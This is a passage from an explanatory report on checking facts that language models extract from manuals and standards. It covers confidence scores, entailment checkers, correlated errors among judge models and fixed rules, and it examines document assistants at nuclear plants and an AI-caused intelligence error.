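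These scores are far more useful than the ones in the Equinor study. In the invented example, a measure that ranked answers as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence would let the reviewer find nearly 90% of the errors by checking a fifth of the facts. But trivia is an easier test, because a wrong answer is usually a different name or number, while Equinor's near misses differ from the correct answers by a verb or a condition.

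Other research is less favourable to stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when seven frontier models were tested, their stated scores failed a validity check every time. Small models reported near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, whether or not they were right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated answers can help.

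Confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. Scores are calibrated when they match the success rate, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90 are right. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for its confidence after it had answered, the average was 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. The scores were too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well. If DeepSeek had given every answer a score of 91, its scores would have been perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't have helped anyone choose which facts to check.

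A fixed threshold is also unreliable because a model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A company should therefore keep the wording fixed and choose the threshold using facts from its own documents that people have checked.

Semantic entropy is a more refined way to measure agreement. It groups repeated answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then calculates

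H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If seven of ten answers make machining mandatory and three only recommend it, H is 0.61. If all ten agree, H is 0. But if the program that forms the groups treats "shall" and "should" as synonyms, it puts all ten answers in one group, and H is again 0.

Repeating the question also repeats the verb that may have caused the error. A more informative test would be to ask what workers "must", "should" and "may" do with the surfaces and see whether the verb in the answer changes with the question. For a database, the designer can avoid the problem by asking for the rules on hydraulic surfaces without using any of these verbs, and adding a required field for the verb in the source.

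### "Not", "unless", "minimum" and units

Other small words can change a requirement just as much. These examples are invented:

| Rule | Altered entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do not open the valve during the test. | Open the valve during the test. | The entry orders what the rule forbids |
| Do not open the valve unless the pressure is zero. | Open the valve when the pressure is zero. | A condition for opening the valve becomes an order to open it |
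| Minimum wall thickness: 12 mm | Wall thickness: 12 mm | An inspector may accept 11.5 mm as close enough |
| Test the pipe at 20 bar. | Test the pipe at 20 psi. | The test uses only 7% of the required pressure, so a weak pipe may pass |

The Equinor cases include a requirement that employees keep manufacturing records for at least ten years. The near miss is only that they should not discard the records after five years, so someone could throw them out in year six.

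Required fields for the unit, the type of limit and any condition would reveal some of these losses, just as a field for the maximum would in the torque database.

Exceptions are the hardest to capture because they may appear outside the extracted passage. Equinor's definition of "shall", which applies throughout the rulebook, allows a deviation only if the company has approved a deviation permit. "The surfaces shall be machined" is a correct extraction, but someone inspecting a rough piston would also need to know whether a permit exists for it, and that information isn't in the passage.

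## Using a second model or fixed rules to check a statement against its source

A reviewer who sees "should be machined" beside the original "shall be machined" can catch the error in seconds, but a long manual requires thousands of such comparisons. A second model can make them much faster. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which uses a second model to measure how often the web pages a chatbot cites support its answers to medical questions.

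Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers about an earlier version, describes the steps:

1. The system generates medical questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and Reddit's AskDocs forum.
2. The chatbot answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The system breaks the answer into separate statements and fetches the cited pages.
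4. GPT-4 acts as the judge and compares each statement with the pages. A statement passes if at least one page cited in the same answer supports it.

The 2025 version tested seven models on 800 questions, producing 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If statements failed independently at that rate, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, so the unsupported statements must cluster in certain answers.

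Many of the cited pages were on the right subject. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Another answer claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded the opposite.

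All these models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. Its accuracy depends on how good the judge is. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is more accurate than a doctor, because a consensus cancels out individual mistakes. If three doctors each err independently on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, any given pair agrees on 82% of the statements. A model that also errs independently on 10% agrees with their majority on 88%.

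### Checking a torque statement step by step

SourceCheckup checks whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. In the numbered version of the torque manual, line 3 is the heading "STEEL BOLTS", line 4 is "Torque the bolts to 40 Nm" and line 5 is "Do not exceed 45 Nm". Suppose a model writes "Tighten the steel bolts to 40 Nm, but never beyond 45 Nm."

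The first step is to split the sentence into statements that make sense on their own. "Never beyond 45 Nm" has to become "The maximum torque for the steel bolts is 45 Nm", or the checker can't match it to the right bolts. Database entries need little splitting because most already hold a single fact.

The second step is to choose the passage. If the entry has an anchor, the program can start with the anchored line and add its heading. Without an anchor, it has to search the manual. The checker then scores how well the passage supports the statement, and the program accepts every statement that scores above a threshold. Here are some invented scores, with a threshold of 0.8:

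| Statement about the steel bolts | Passage | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target torque is 40 Nm | Lines 3–4 | 0.98 | Accepted |
| The target torque is 45 Nm | Lines 3–5 | 0.04 | Flagged, correctly |
| The maximum torque is 45 Nm | Line 5 | 0.60 | Flagged, because the heading is missing |
| The maximum torque is 45 Nm | Lines 3–5 | 0.97 | Accepted |
| The maximum is 5 Nm above the target | Lines 3–4 | 0.10 | Flagged, because the maximum is missing |
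| The maximum is 5 Nm above the target | Lines 3 and 5 | 0.12 | Flagged, because the target is missing |
| The maximum is 5 Nm above the target | Lines 3–5 | 0.93 | Accepted |

The 5 Nm in the last statement is the difference between two numbers on different lines, so checking it requires both lines, and splitting the statement wouldn't help. A checker that compares the statement with one line at a time will reject it. SourceCheckup's rule has the same weakness when the evidence is spread over two web pages. The checker therefore has to see all the evidence for a statement together.

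Adding more text to the passage can make the check less reliable. If the passage also includes the aluminium bolts on lines 6 to 8, the checker may compare a statement about steel bolts with the limit for aluminium ones.

An entailment check can't find omissions unless a designer also runs it in reverse, taking each sentence of the manual and testing whether any database entry supports it. If the database has no maximum torque, the reverse check will flag "Do not exceed 45 Nm".

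### Exact quotations that prove too little

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines. The models received the relevant sections and had to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. A fixed rule compared each quotation with the guideline. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim.

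| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | The same, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly but usually too little. In one answer, it advised daily aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave the dose and purpose without the starting week. Only two of its 645 claims with quotations had no support at all.

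Instructions and style explain much of this. The prompt asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for one that supports every point of the claim, Opus 5's rate rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Long sentences were also harder to support. Among Opus 5's claims with quotations, 59% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 still did better at every length.

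The last column probably overstates how well the guideline supports the claims. For each claim with an unsupported detail, the judge searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, and a program confirmed that the passage the judge returned appeared in those sections. Nobody checked whether the passage supported the claim.

The rule for exact quotations can also let through a quotation that changes the source's meaning, because it accepts an ellipsis in the middle if the pieces on either side are long enough and occur in the right order. "The steel bolts shall … exceed 40 Nm" would pass even if the ellipsis replaced "not". Few quotations in the study used an ellipsis, and a company could forbid ellipses when quoting limits and prohibitions.

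SourceCheckup let a whole web page count as evidence, so these figures don't mean that models have got worse since then. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are a closer comparison. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected them for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

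In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who rated a clinical assistant found that 60.6% of its cited sources supported its answers. The way models cite may be one reason for such low rates. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that answers from retrieved text and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

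Extracting one number is much easier than writing a cited answer. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, GPT-5 mini was 99.0% to 99.7% accurate at extracting measurements such as the size of the largest lung nodule.

An unsupported statement can still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well sources supported an overview and its accuracy by doctors' criteria. The clinical assistant, however, was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% when none did. The difference between a supported statement and a true one hardly matters for a torque database, because every entry has to come from the manual.

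### How often the checker is wrong

Two of the researchers on *Verifiable by Construction* labelled 70 of the judge's cases without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. When they disagreed with the judge (six cases for one, eight for the other), they always found more support than it had, which is the safer kind of error. But by the rule of three, up to 10% of the claims it accepts could be wrong.

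GPT-5 mini gave similar results to DeepSeek when used as the judge, but Grok 4.3 was stricter. It found full support for only 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims, compared with 73.5% for DeepSeek. A support rate therefore means little unless the judge is named.

Agnoli and colleagues checked statements with HallOumi, a smaller model built for this task. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the other 19, people found support that HallOumi had missed, so Agnoli and colleagues raised their estimate of how many statements were supported. HallOumi can't check a statement against a page it can't read, so they labeled such cases separately unless another cited page supported the statement, which is better than counting them as errors.

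False alarms can outnumber real findings when a model searches a whole document for mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted 374 true findings and 1,106 false ones when a model reviewed its own output, and 771 true and 1,988 false when a different model did the review. In both cases, about a quarter of the reported errors were real.

### What remains after a check

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 facts and 33 are wrong, which is about the error rate in the airport study. A checker catches 90% of the wrong facts and also flags 5% of the right ones:

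- Of the 33 wrong facts, it flags about 30 and accepts about 3.
- Of the 967 right facts, it flags about 48 and accepts about 919.
- The database therefore accepts 922 facts without human review, and about 0.36% of them are wrong.

If e is the share of facts that are wrong, c the share of wrong facts that the checker catches and f the share of right facts that it flags, then

remaining error rate = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

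People have to review 78 facts instead of 1,000. At two minutes each, that takes less than three hours instead of 33. The remaining error rate is about a ninth of the original, which is a good result for a check that takes so little work. But three of the 922 facts that people don't review are still wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

Changing the threshold trades errors for work. The first and last rows here use invented rates for a looser and a stricter setting:

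| Wrong facts caught | Right facts flagged | Facts for people to check | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | 34 | 8 | 0.85% |
| 90% | 5% | 78 | 3 | 0.36% |
| 97% | 20% | 225 | 1 | 0.13% |

Losing 225 facts to the strict threshold may be acceptable for a torque limit. A company could use that threshold for limits and prohibitions and a looser one for part descriptions.

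As extraction improves, each flag is less likely to mark a real error. If only 5 of the 1,000 facts are wrong, the middle setting still flags about 50 correct ones, so only one flag in 12 is a real error. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real errors too.

A company also has to measure the 90% catch rate. It can plant errors in correct entries, such as changing 45 Nm to 54 Nm, and count how many the checker catches. If it catches 90 of 100, the true rate could be between 83% and 94%, and at 83% the checker would miss nearly six of the 33 errors. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the mistakes models make.

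### Why a second checker removes fewer errors than expected

The miss rates of two checkers can be multiplied only if the checkers fail independently, and language models do not fail independently. If two checkers did, and each missed 10% of the errors, together they would miss 1%, leaving about 0.3 of the 33 errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would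 have made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on entailment checks directly. Nine models from seven companies each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. The right answer was the majority vote of 100 people. For every pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is then

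k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. On this dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On another dataset, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

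Kohli's sentence pairs are harder to judge than statements about torque limits. Many were chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Kohli's average correlation can be applied to the torque calculation. If each checker misses a share m of the errors and the correlation is r, both miss a share m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.1 and r = 0.39, both miss 4.5% of the errors.

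| Checkers | Errors accepted, of 33 | Right facts flagged, of 967 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3 | 48 |
| Two, if independent | 0.3 | 94 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.39 | 1.5 | 76 |

The second checker still removes more than half of the errors the first one misses. But a company that multiplied the two checkers' miss rates to estimate how many errors would remain would expect one in about 2,600 accepted facts and get one in about 600.

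Newer models also make mistakes on the same facts in real extraction work. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 facts from eight orthopaedic studies. Both models got the same 15 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, their individual error rates would predict about one shared error.

Running one model repeatedly is no substitute for checking its output with a second model or fixed rules, because it can make the same error every time. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, seven models extracted each value five times, and 4.4% of the values were wrong in all five runs. Disagreement between models is more useful because it identifies cases that a person should check, though the cause isn't always a model error. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), both models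 and people disagreed about why the police had stopped a driver, because the instructions were unclear about whether to classify erratic driving as suspected drink-driving or as a traffic offence.

Two models will also both fail if they receive the same damaged text. In the converted bolt table, the aluminium maximum of 28 Nm ended up in the column for lubricated bolts, so any checker that reads that table will find the wrong entry fully supported. A checker that reads an image of the page may catch the error.

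### What fixed rules can catch

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes an error that four models from different families made on a chemistry question. They gave the energy per mole, 1,900 kJ/mol, when the correct answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. Adding more models that make the same error would only have increased the agreement. A two-line program that compares the answer's unit with the required unit would have caught the error.

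A fixed rule can't misread a sentence, because it doesn't read sentences. It tests the extracted value against something already known. These are the main kinds, applied to the torque database:

| Rule | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A torque in bar, or with no unit | 54 Nm instead of 45 Nm |
| Permitted range | 450 Nm for a small bolt | 54 Nm instead of 45 Nm |
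| Part-number lookup | A letter O in place of a zero, if no such part exists | The number of a different, real bolt |
| Ontology constraint | A torque assigned to a manual page instead of a bolt | A torque assigned to the wrong bolt |
| Comparison with an approved database | 54 Nm where the approved value is 45 Nm | An error that is already in the approved database |

A unit rule should convert values as well as check labels, because the program can detect that 40 foot-pounds is too high only after converting it to newton-metres.

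Rules that compare two fields often catch more errors than range checks. For example, a rule that a target torque must not exceed its maximum will flag an entry that swaps 40 and 45 Nm. Lubricated bolts need less torque than dry ones to reach the same tightness. If an engineer adds this as a rule, it will flag the shifted aluminium entry, which lists 25 Nm for dry bolts and 28 Nm for lubricated ones. The quotation, file hash and entailment checks all missed this error.

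Someone has to think of each rule in advance, and a rule can be wrong. If a new alloy bolt needs 450 Nm, the range check will flag a correct entry. When an entry breaks a rule, it is therefore safest to send it to a person rather than delete or "correct" it.

Comparison with an approved database is the only rule in the table that catches 54 Nm. It suits a new edition of a manual, where most values should be unchanged. The program needs a rule for when two values count as the same. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), which compares data that two models extracted from materials research, requires an exact match for categories and allows a tolerance for numbers. A tolerance makes sense for measurements but is dangerous for limits. If edition 8 lowers the maximum from 45 to 42 Nm, a program with a 10% tolerance would treat the two as equal.

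A mismatch also doesn't show which side is wrong. *EviStreams* (2026) examined 1,003 differences between extracted and reference data from medical studies. Only about 30% were model errors. Most of the rest came from mistakes in the reference data, different conventions, ambiguous cases or the scoring. The tests with seven models also exposed errors in the dataset used as the answer key, including a wrong conversion factor. These errors were easy to spot because almost all the models' answers differed from the key. In this case, agreement between models was useful evidence, but a person still had to check the original papers.

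Fixed rules help most when models agree on a wrong answer. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues for adding a different kind of evidence to a panel of models. It mentions a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that runs a logic program when five models split three to two. That saves computing time but misses cases where all five make the same mistake. Unit and range checks take almost no computing time, so a torque database can run them on every entry.

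### Checking railway software against its standard

Some checks require comparing two documents. Before a railway can use safety-critical software, an independent assessor has to judge whether the developer followed the applicable European standard, EN 50716. The assessor compares the standard's requirements with thousands of pages about the project. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to help.

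For each question, such as whether the project has a verification report, one search covers the project's documents and another covers the standard. Each search ranks passages by a score weighted 75% on similarity of meaning and 25% on matching words, and takes the top ten. Another model reduces each set of ten to four, and the language model answers the question from the resulting eight passages.

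An earlier version of this system sometimes confused a requirement with evidence that the project met it. For example, if the standard requires a record of every failed test, a model could cite that requirement as evidence that the project keeps such a record. The system also generated justifications for irrelevant passages just because the search had returned them.

Bolton and colleagues tried to fix both problems by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, which means training it further on examples of one task. They turned the "shall" statements of EN 50128, the standard that EN 50716 replaced, into questions and added others from internal guidance, 577 in total. GPT-4o matched each passage from 11 software projects with the question it fitted best.

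Every training example contained four project passages, of which one to four were relevant. The rest were distractors taken from elsewhere in the training documents. Relevant passages from the standard were mixed with distractors in the same way. GPT-4o wrote the target answer from the relevant passages alone, with exact quotations from the project documents. The smaller model then had to learn to produce that answer with the distractors present.

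The method matched each passage with only one question, but a test report may be evidence for several. The report could therefore appear as a distractor for a question that it helps to answer, which would train the model to ignore real evidence.

Assessors reviewed about 10% of the training answers. They changed roughly 30% of those and made major corrections to about 5%. Bolton and colleagues considered this error rate low enough to leave the rest unreviewed. If the unreviewed answers needed major correction at the same rate, about 150 of the 3,422 training examples still contained serious errors.

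An assessor who did not know which model had written each answer rated answers to 56 new questions about a project that was not in the training data. The average score rose from 6.50 to 6.98 out of 10 (7%). The fine-tuned model cited fewer irrelevant documents but was sometimes too cautious in drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete documents.

The gain is small and based on one assessor's ratings, and the study doesn't report how much those ratings varied. The study also has no version of the model trained without distractors, so it can't show whether the distractors caused the gain. The abstract of the journal version (Bolton et al., 2026, *IEEE Access*) mentions an improvement but no longer gives the 7% figure. Bolton and colleagues suggested in 2025 that larger models might not need this training, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini.

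A better model wouldn't remove DRAFT's limit of four passages. If DRAFT finds no evidence of a verification report, that shows only that those four passages contain none, and the project in the test had 1,055 pages.

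## Assistants at nuclear plants: leaving the check to the reader

DRAFT only advises the railway assessor, who makes the decision. US nuclear plants have adopted document assistants that work in a similar way. The software finds passages and writes an answer, which the person who asked has to check. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered that year at nearly all of the country's 94 power reactors and accepted at most of them. The report, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length, also says that the two assistants it describes "report to humans" and stay well away from plant operations.

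One of them is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the California startup Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. Three industry bodies helped develop it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which promotes safety among operators; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Commercial plants that belong to these groups can use it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for a symposium at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager. Several plant operators sit on the oversight committee.

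The other assistant comes from Nuclearn, a startup that claims more than 65 US partners. Its products help plants look up how they solved earlier problems and file paperwork with the government faster. Some operators build their own tools. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes how Southern Nuclear used Microsoft Copilot to make agents that gather maintenance information for planners and technicians.

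### What NIVA searches and cites

NIVA has two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from regulatory and industry documents. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events by meaning and keyword, and users can then ask questions about the results. NEI Magazine, a trade magazine that doesn't belong to the Nuclear Energy Institute, reports that every answer has in-text citations for users to check.

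The design uses retrieval-augmented generation. Atomic Canyon's FERMI models handle the search by converting text into vectors. The company trained them on about 53 million pages using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese article about the IEEE Spectrum report, describes those pages as public NRC data. The training helps the search recognise, for example, that "RCP" means a reactor coolant pump. However, an answer can cite one of the training pages only if it is also in the collection that NIVA searches.

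World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists the documents behind the Knowledge Assistant. They don't all have the same authority at a plant:

| Document | Content | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| NRC regulatory guides | Methods that NRC staff accept for meeting a regulation | Voluntary, unless the plant has committed to them |
| NUREGs | NRC technical reports | Mostly background |
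| Nuclear Energy Institute guidance | Industry methods for meeting requirements | Voluntary, unless the plant has committed to them |
| INPO standards | What the industry expects of its members | INPO evaluates plants against them |
| EPRI technical reports | Research and practical advice | Advisory, unless a plant procedure adopts them |

None of these is the approved procedure for a particular valve at a particular plant. Suppose an EPRI report suggests 40 Nm for a type of bolt, but the plant's procedure specifies 35 Nm because its valve has a softer gasket. Even if NIVA quoted the report accurately, a mechanic who used that figure would overtighten the bolt. The newest edition isn't always the right one either, because a plant's licence may commit it to an older revision of a regulatory guide. The reader therefore has to check whether the cited document governs the job.

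Atomic Canyon also has software that searches a plant's own records. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California signed an agreement with the company in November 2024, and the plant uses the software to search more than 2 billion pages.

### Company claims and missing numbers

NEI Magazine's article states that testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations. This appears to be the company's claim, and the article doesn't give an error rate or the number of questions tested. The claim also concerns the FERMI models, which produce vectors rather than text. These models can return the wrong passage, but an invented statement would come from the language model that writes the answer.

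EPRI was more careful, warning on its first slide that all the screenshots show "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The slides date from March 2026, during a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, the operator of 21 reactors.

Better evidence may come from tests that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory announced in September 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports that the company allowed six months to prepare the datasets and metrics, and planned to publish the data, scoring criteria and software under open licences. A plant could use the tests to measure how often an assistant finds the right passage. NEI Magazine's article on the launch, 11 months after the announcement, doesn't mention a score.

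### The safety case

The argument for using these assistants in nuclear plants is that they change only how staff find a document. An engineer who used to search an index now asks a question, but still has to read the original document. The plant's reviews apply to the engineer's work as before. For example, US quality rules for reactors already require someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design.

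The people behind the tools describe them as leaving the check to the reader. 凤凰网 reports that Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, doesn't expect AI to make decisions about running plants in the short or long term. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge, similarly says in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that people perform the final validation of licensing documents.

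Readers can check the original and still save time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the models are meant to reduce the time and labour that the industry spends searching documents. For example, if an assistant cut a ten-minute search to one minute, a two-minute check would still leave seven minutes saved.

The second person's check is less useful than it seems if both people start from the same answer. In the Cessna study, the search found the page where the installation procedure for the GIA 63 begins but missed a caution three pages later. If an engineer and a colleague both read only the cited page, the colleague may well catch a number that the engineer misread, but neither will see the caution. To find it, the colleague has to start from the controlled manual and read the whole section.

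### When the assistant suggests a diagnosis

A third assistant, for troubleshooting, would come closer to plant operations. In March, EPRI scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch its pilot was still planned for later in the year. NEI Magazine says it will guide staff step by step through equipment problems and suggest what may have failed. Citations are supposed to let engineers "instantly verify" each suggestion before acting on it.

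Leaving the check to the reader may work for a torque limit, which the reader can compare with one sentence in the source, but it doesn't work for a diagnosis. Suppose a pump is vibrating and the assistant suggests replacing its bearings. It cites a report that worn bearings cause vibration and a record showing that this pump's bearings are eight years old. Both citations are correct, but a misaligned shaft also causes vibration, and neither document shows when this pump's shaft was last aligned. To verify the diagnosis, the engineer has to list the other possible causes and rule them out, which is most of the work of troubleshooting.

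One remedy is for engineers to list causes themselves before they see the assistant's list. This takes longer, but it gives the plant a second opinion that the assistant hasn't influenced. Without such a step, a person would still make every decision, as in IEEE Spectrum's description, but the software would largely determine which parts that person inspected.

### Why readers may stop opening citations

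Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. The drug manufacturer's quality team did something similar when it approved every rating from a tool that consistently underrated the risks at one site. The title of the clinical study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* refers to the same problem. An assistant can make doctors more accurate on average and still lead them to accept some of its errors.

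In that study, the assistant was also much less reliable when none of its sources supported the answer, though even supported answers were sometimes wrong. An answer with a useless citation looks as well documented as one with a good citation, so a doctor can tell them apart only by opening the sources.

How many errors get past the readers depends on their habits as well as on the assistant. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, v the share whose sources the reader opens, and d the share of errors that a reader notices after opening them, then

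errors that get through = e(1 − v × d)

These figures are invented:

| Assistant | Wrong answers | Sources opened | Errors noticed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3% | 90% | 90% | 0.57% |
| Better version, same habits | 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Better version, after readers relax | 1% | 30% | 90% | 0.73% |

In the last row, the assistant makes a third as many errors as the first version, but more of them get through. When one answer in a hundred is wrong, someone who opens every source spends more than three hours for each error found, and most people with other work would start skipping some. A plant that relies on this check should therefore measure it. Software can log whether a user opened the cited page, but not whether the user read it. NEI Magazine's article has no such figures for the NIVA pilot.

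Highlighting the cited sentence makes checking faster, so readers may check more often, but it also encourages them to stop reading there. Suppose that with highlighting, readers open 90% of sources. In those, they notice 95% of the errors that the highlighted sentence exposes, but only 10% of those that depend on text elsewhere. Without highlighting, they open only half of the sources but read the whole section and notice 80% of both kinds of error, so they catch 40% overall. With these invented numbers, highlighting catches more errors if the highlighted sentence exposes more than about 40% of them. It could catch fewer in a manual with many exceptions on other pages.

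A plant could find the actual figures by experiment. It would give half of its staff highlighted sentences and the other half whole sections, insert both kinds of error in the answers, and compare detection rates and times. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 90% would require showing each group about 200 inserted errors, or more if only a few people took part.

### A check made with aircraft in the air

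CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst also used AI to write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

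Officials looked into the report and found the error while military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying this happened "only just before the planned operation".

Much of this is unconfirmed. CNN relied on four unnamed people, two of whom described the preparations to board. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, but the published details don't show whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread the manifest or repeated a false source. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

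If the account is right, the check worked, but it came after the report had set aircraft and boarding teams in motion. The second use of AI made an earlier check less likely, because the report looked like any other. According to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at a nuclear plant if an engineer copies an assistant's answer into a work order without the citation or any warning that nobody has verified the text. The plant could require the citation and warning to stay with the text until a named person has read the source and signed for the text.

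### What it costs to check 10,000 facts

An assistant writes a new answer each time, so somebody has to check each one, whereas a database of extracted facts can be reviewed once, before anyone uses it. At two minutes per fact, reviewing 10,000 facts takes about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. If staff instead checked each fact every time they used it, and used each one 20 times, they would spend about 6,700 hours. Reviewing the facts first takes less time if the average fact is used more than once.

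It is also safer. Suppose the database contains a wrong torque limit, 20 mechanics look it up, and each has an 80% chance of noticing the error. On average, four of them will act on the wrong limit. If the first mechanic to notice reports it and the company corrects the entry, the average falls to 0.25. Reporting helps less with an assistant's answers, because correcting one answer doesn't stop the model from giving the next person the same wrong one.

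Few companies will want to spend 333 hours on every manual, and not every fact deserves the same effort. Here is one way to divide the work:

| Facts | Number | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, prohibitions and safety steps | 1,500 | Two people separately check every fact | 100 |
| Everything else | 8,500 | One person checks 300 chosen at random | 10 |

This takes a third of the time, and the critical facts get two reviews instead of one. The price is that many errors may remain in the other group. If the reviewer finds none in 300 facts, the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 1%, or 85 wrong entries. That assumes a reviewer who never misses an error. If the reviewer notices only a share d of them, the upper bound becomes

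3 ÷ (n × d)

With n = 300 and d = 0.8, it is 1.25%, or about 106 wrong entries.

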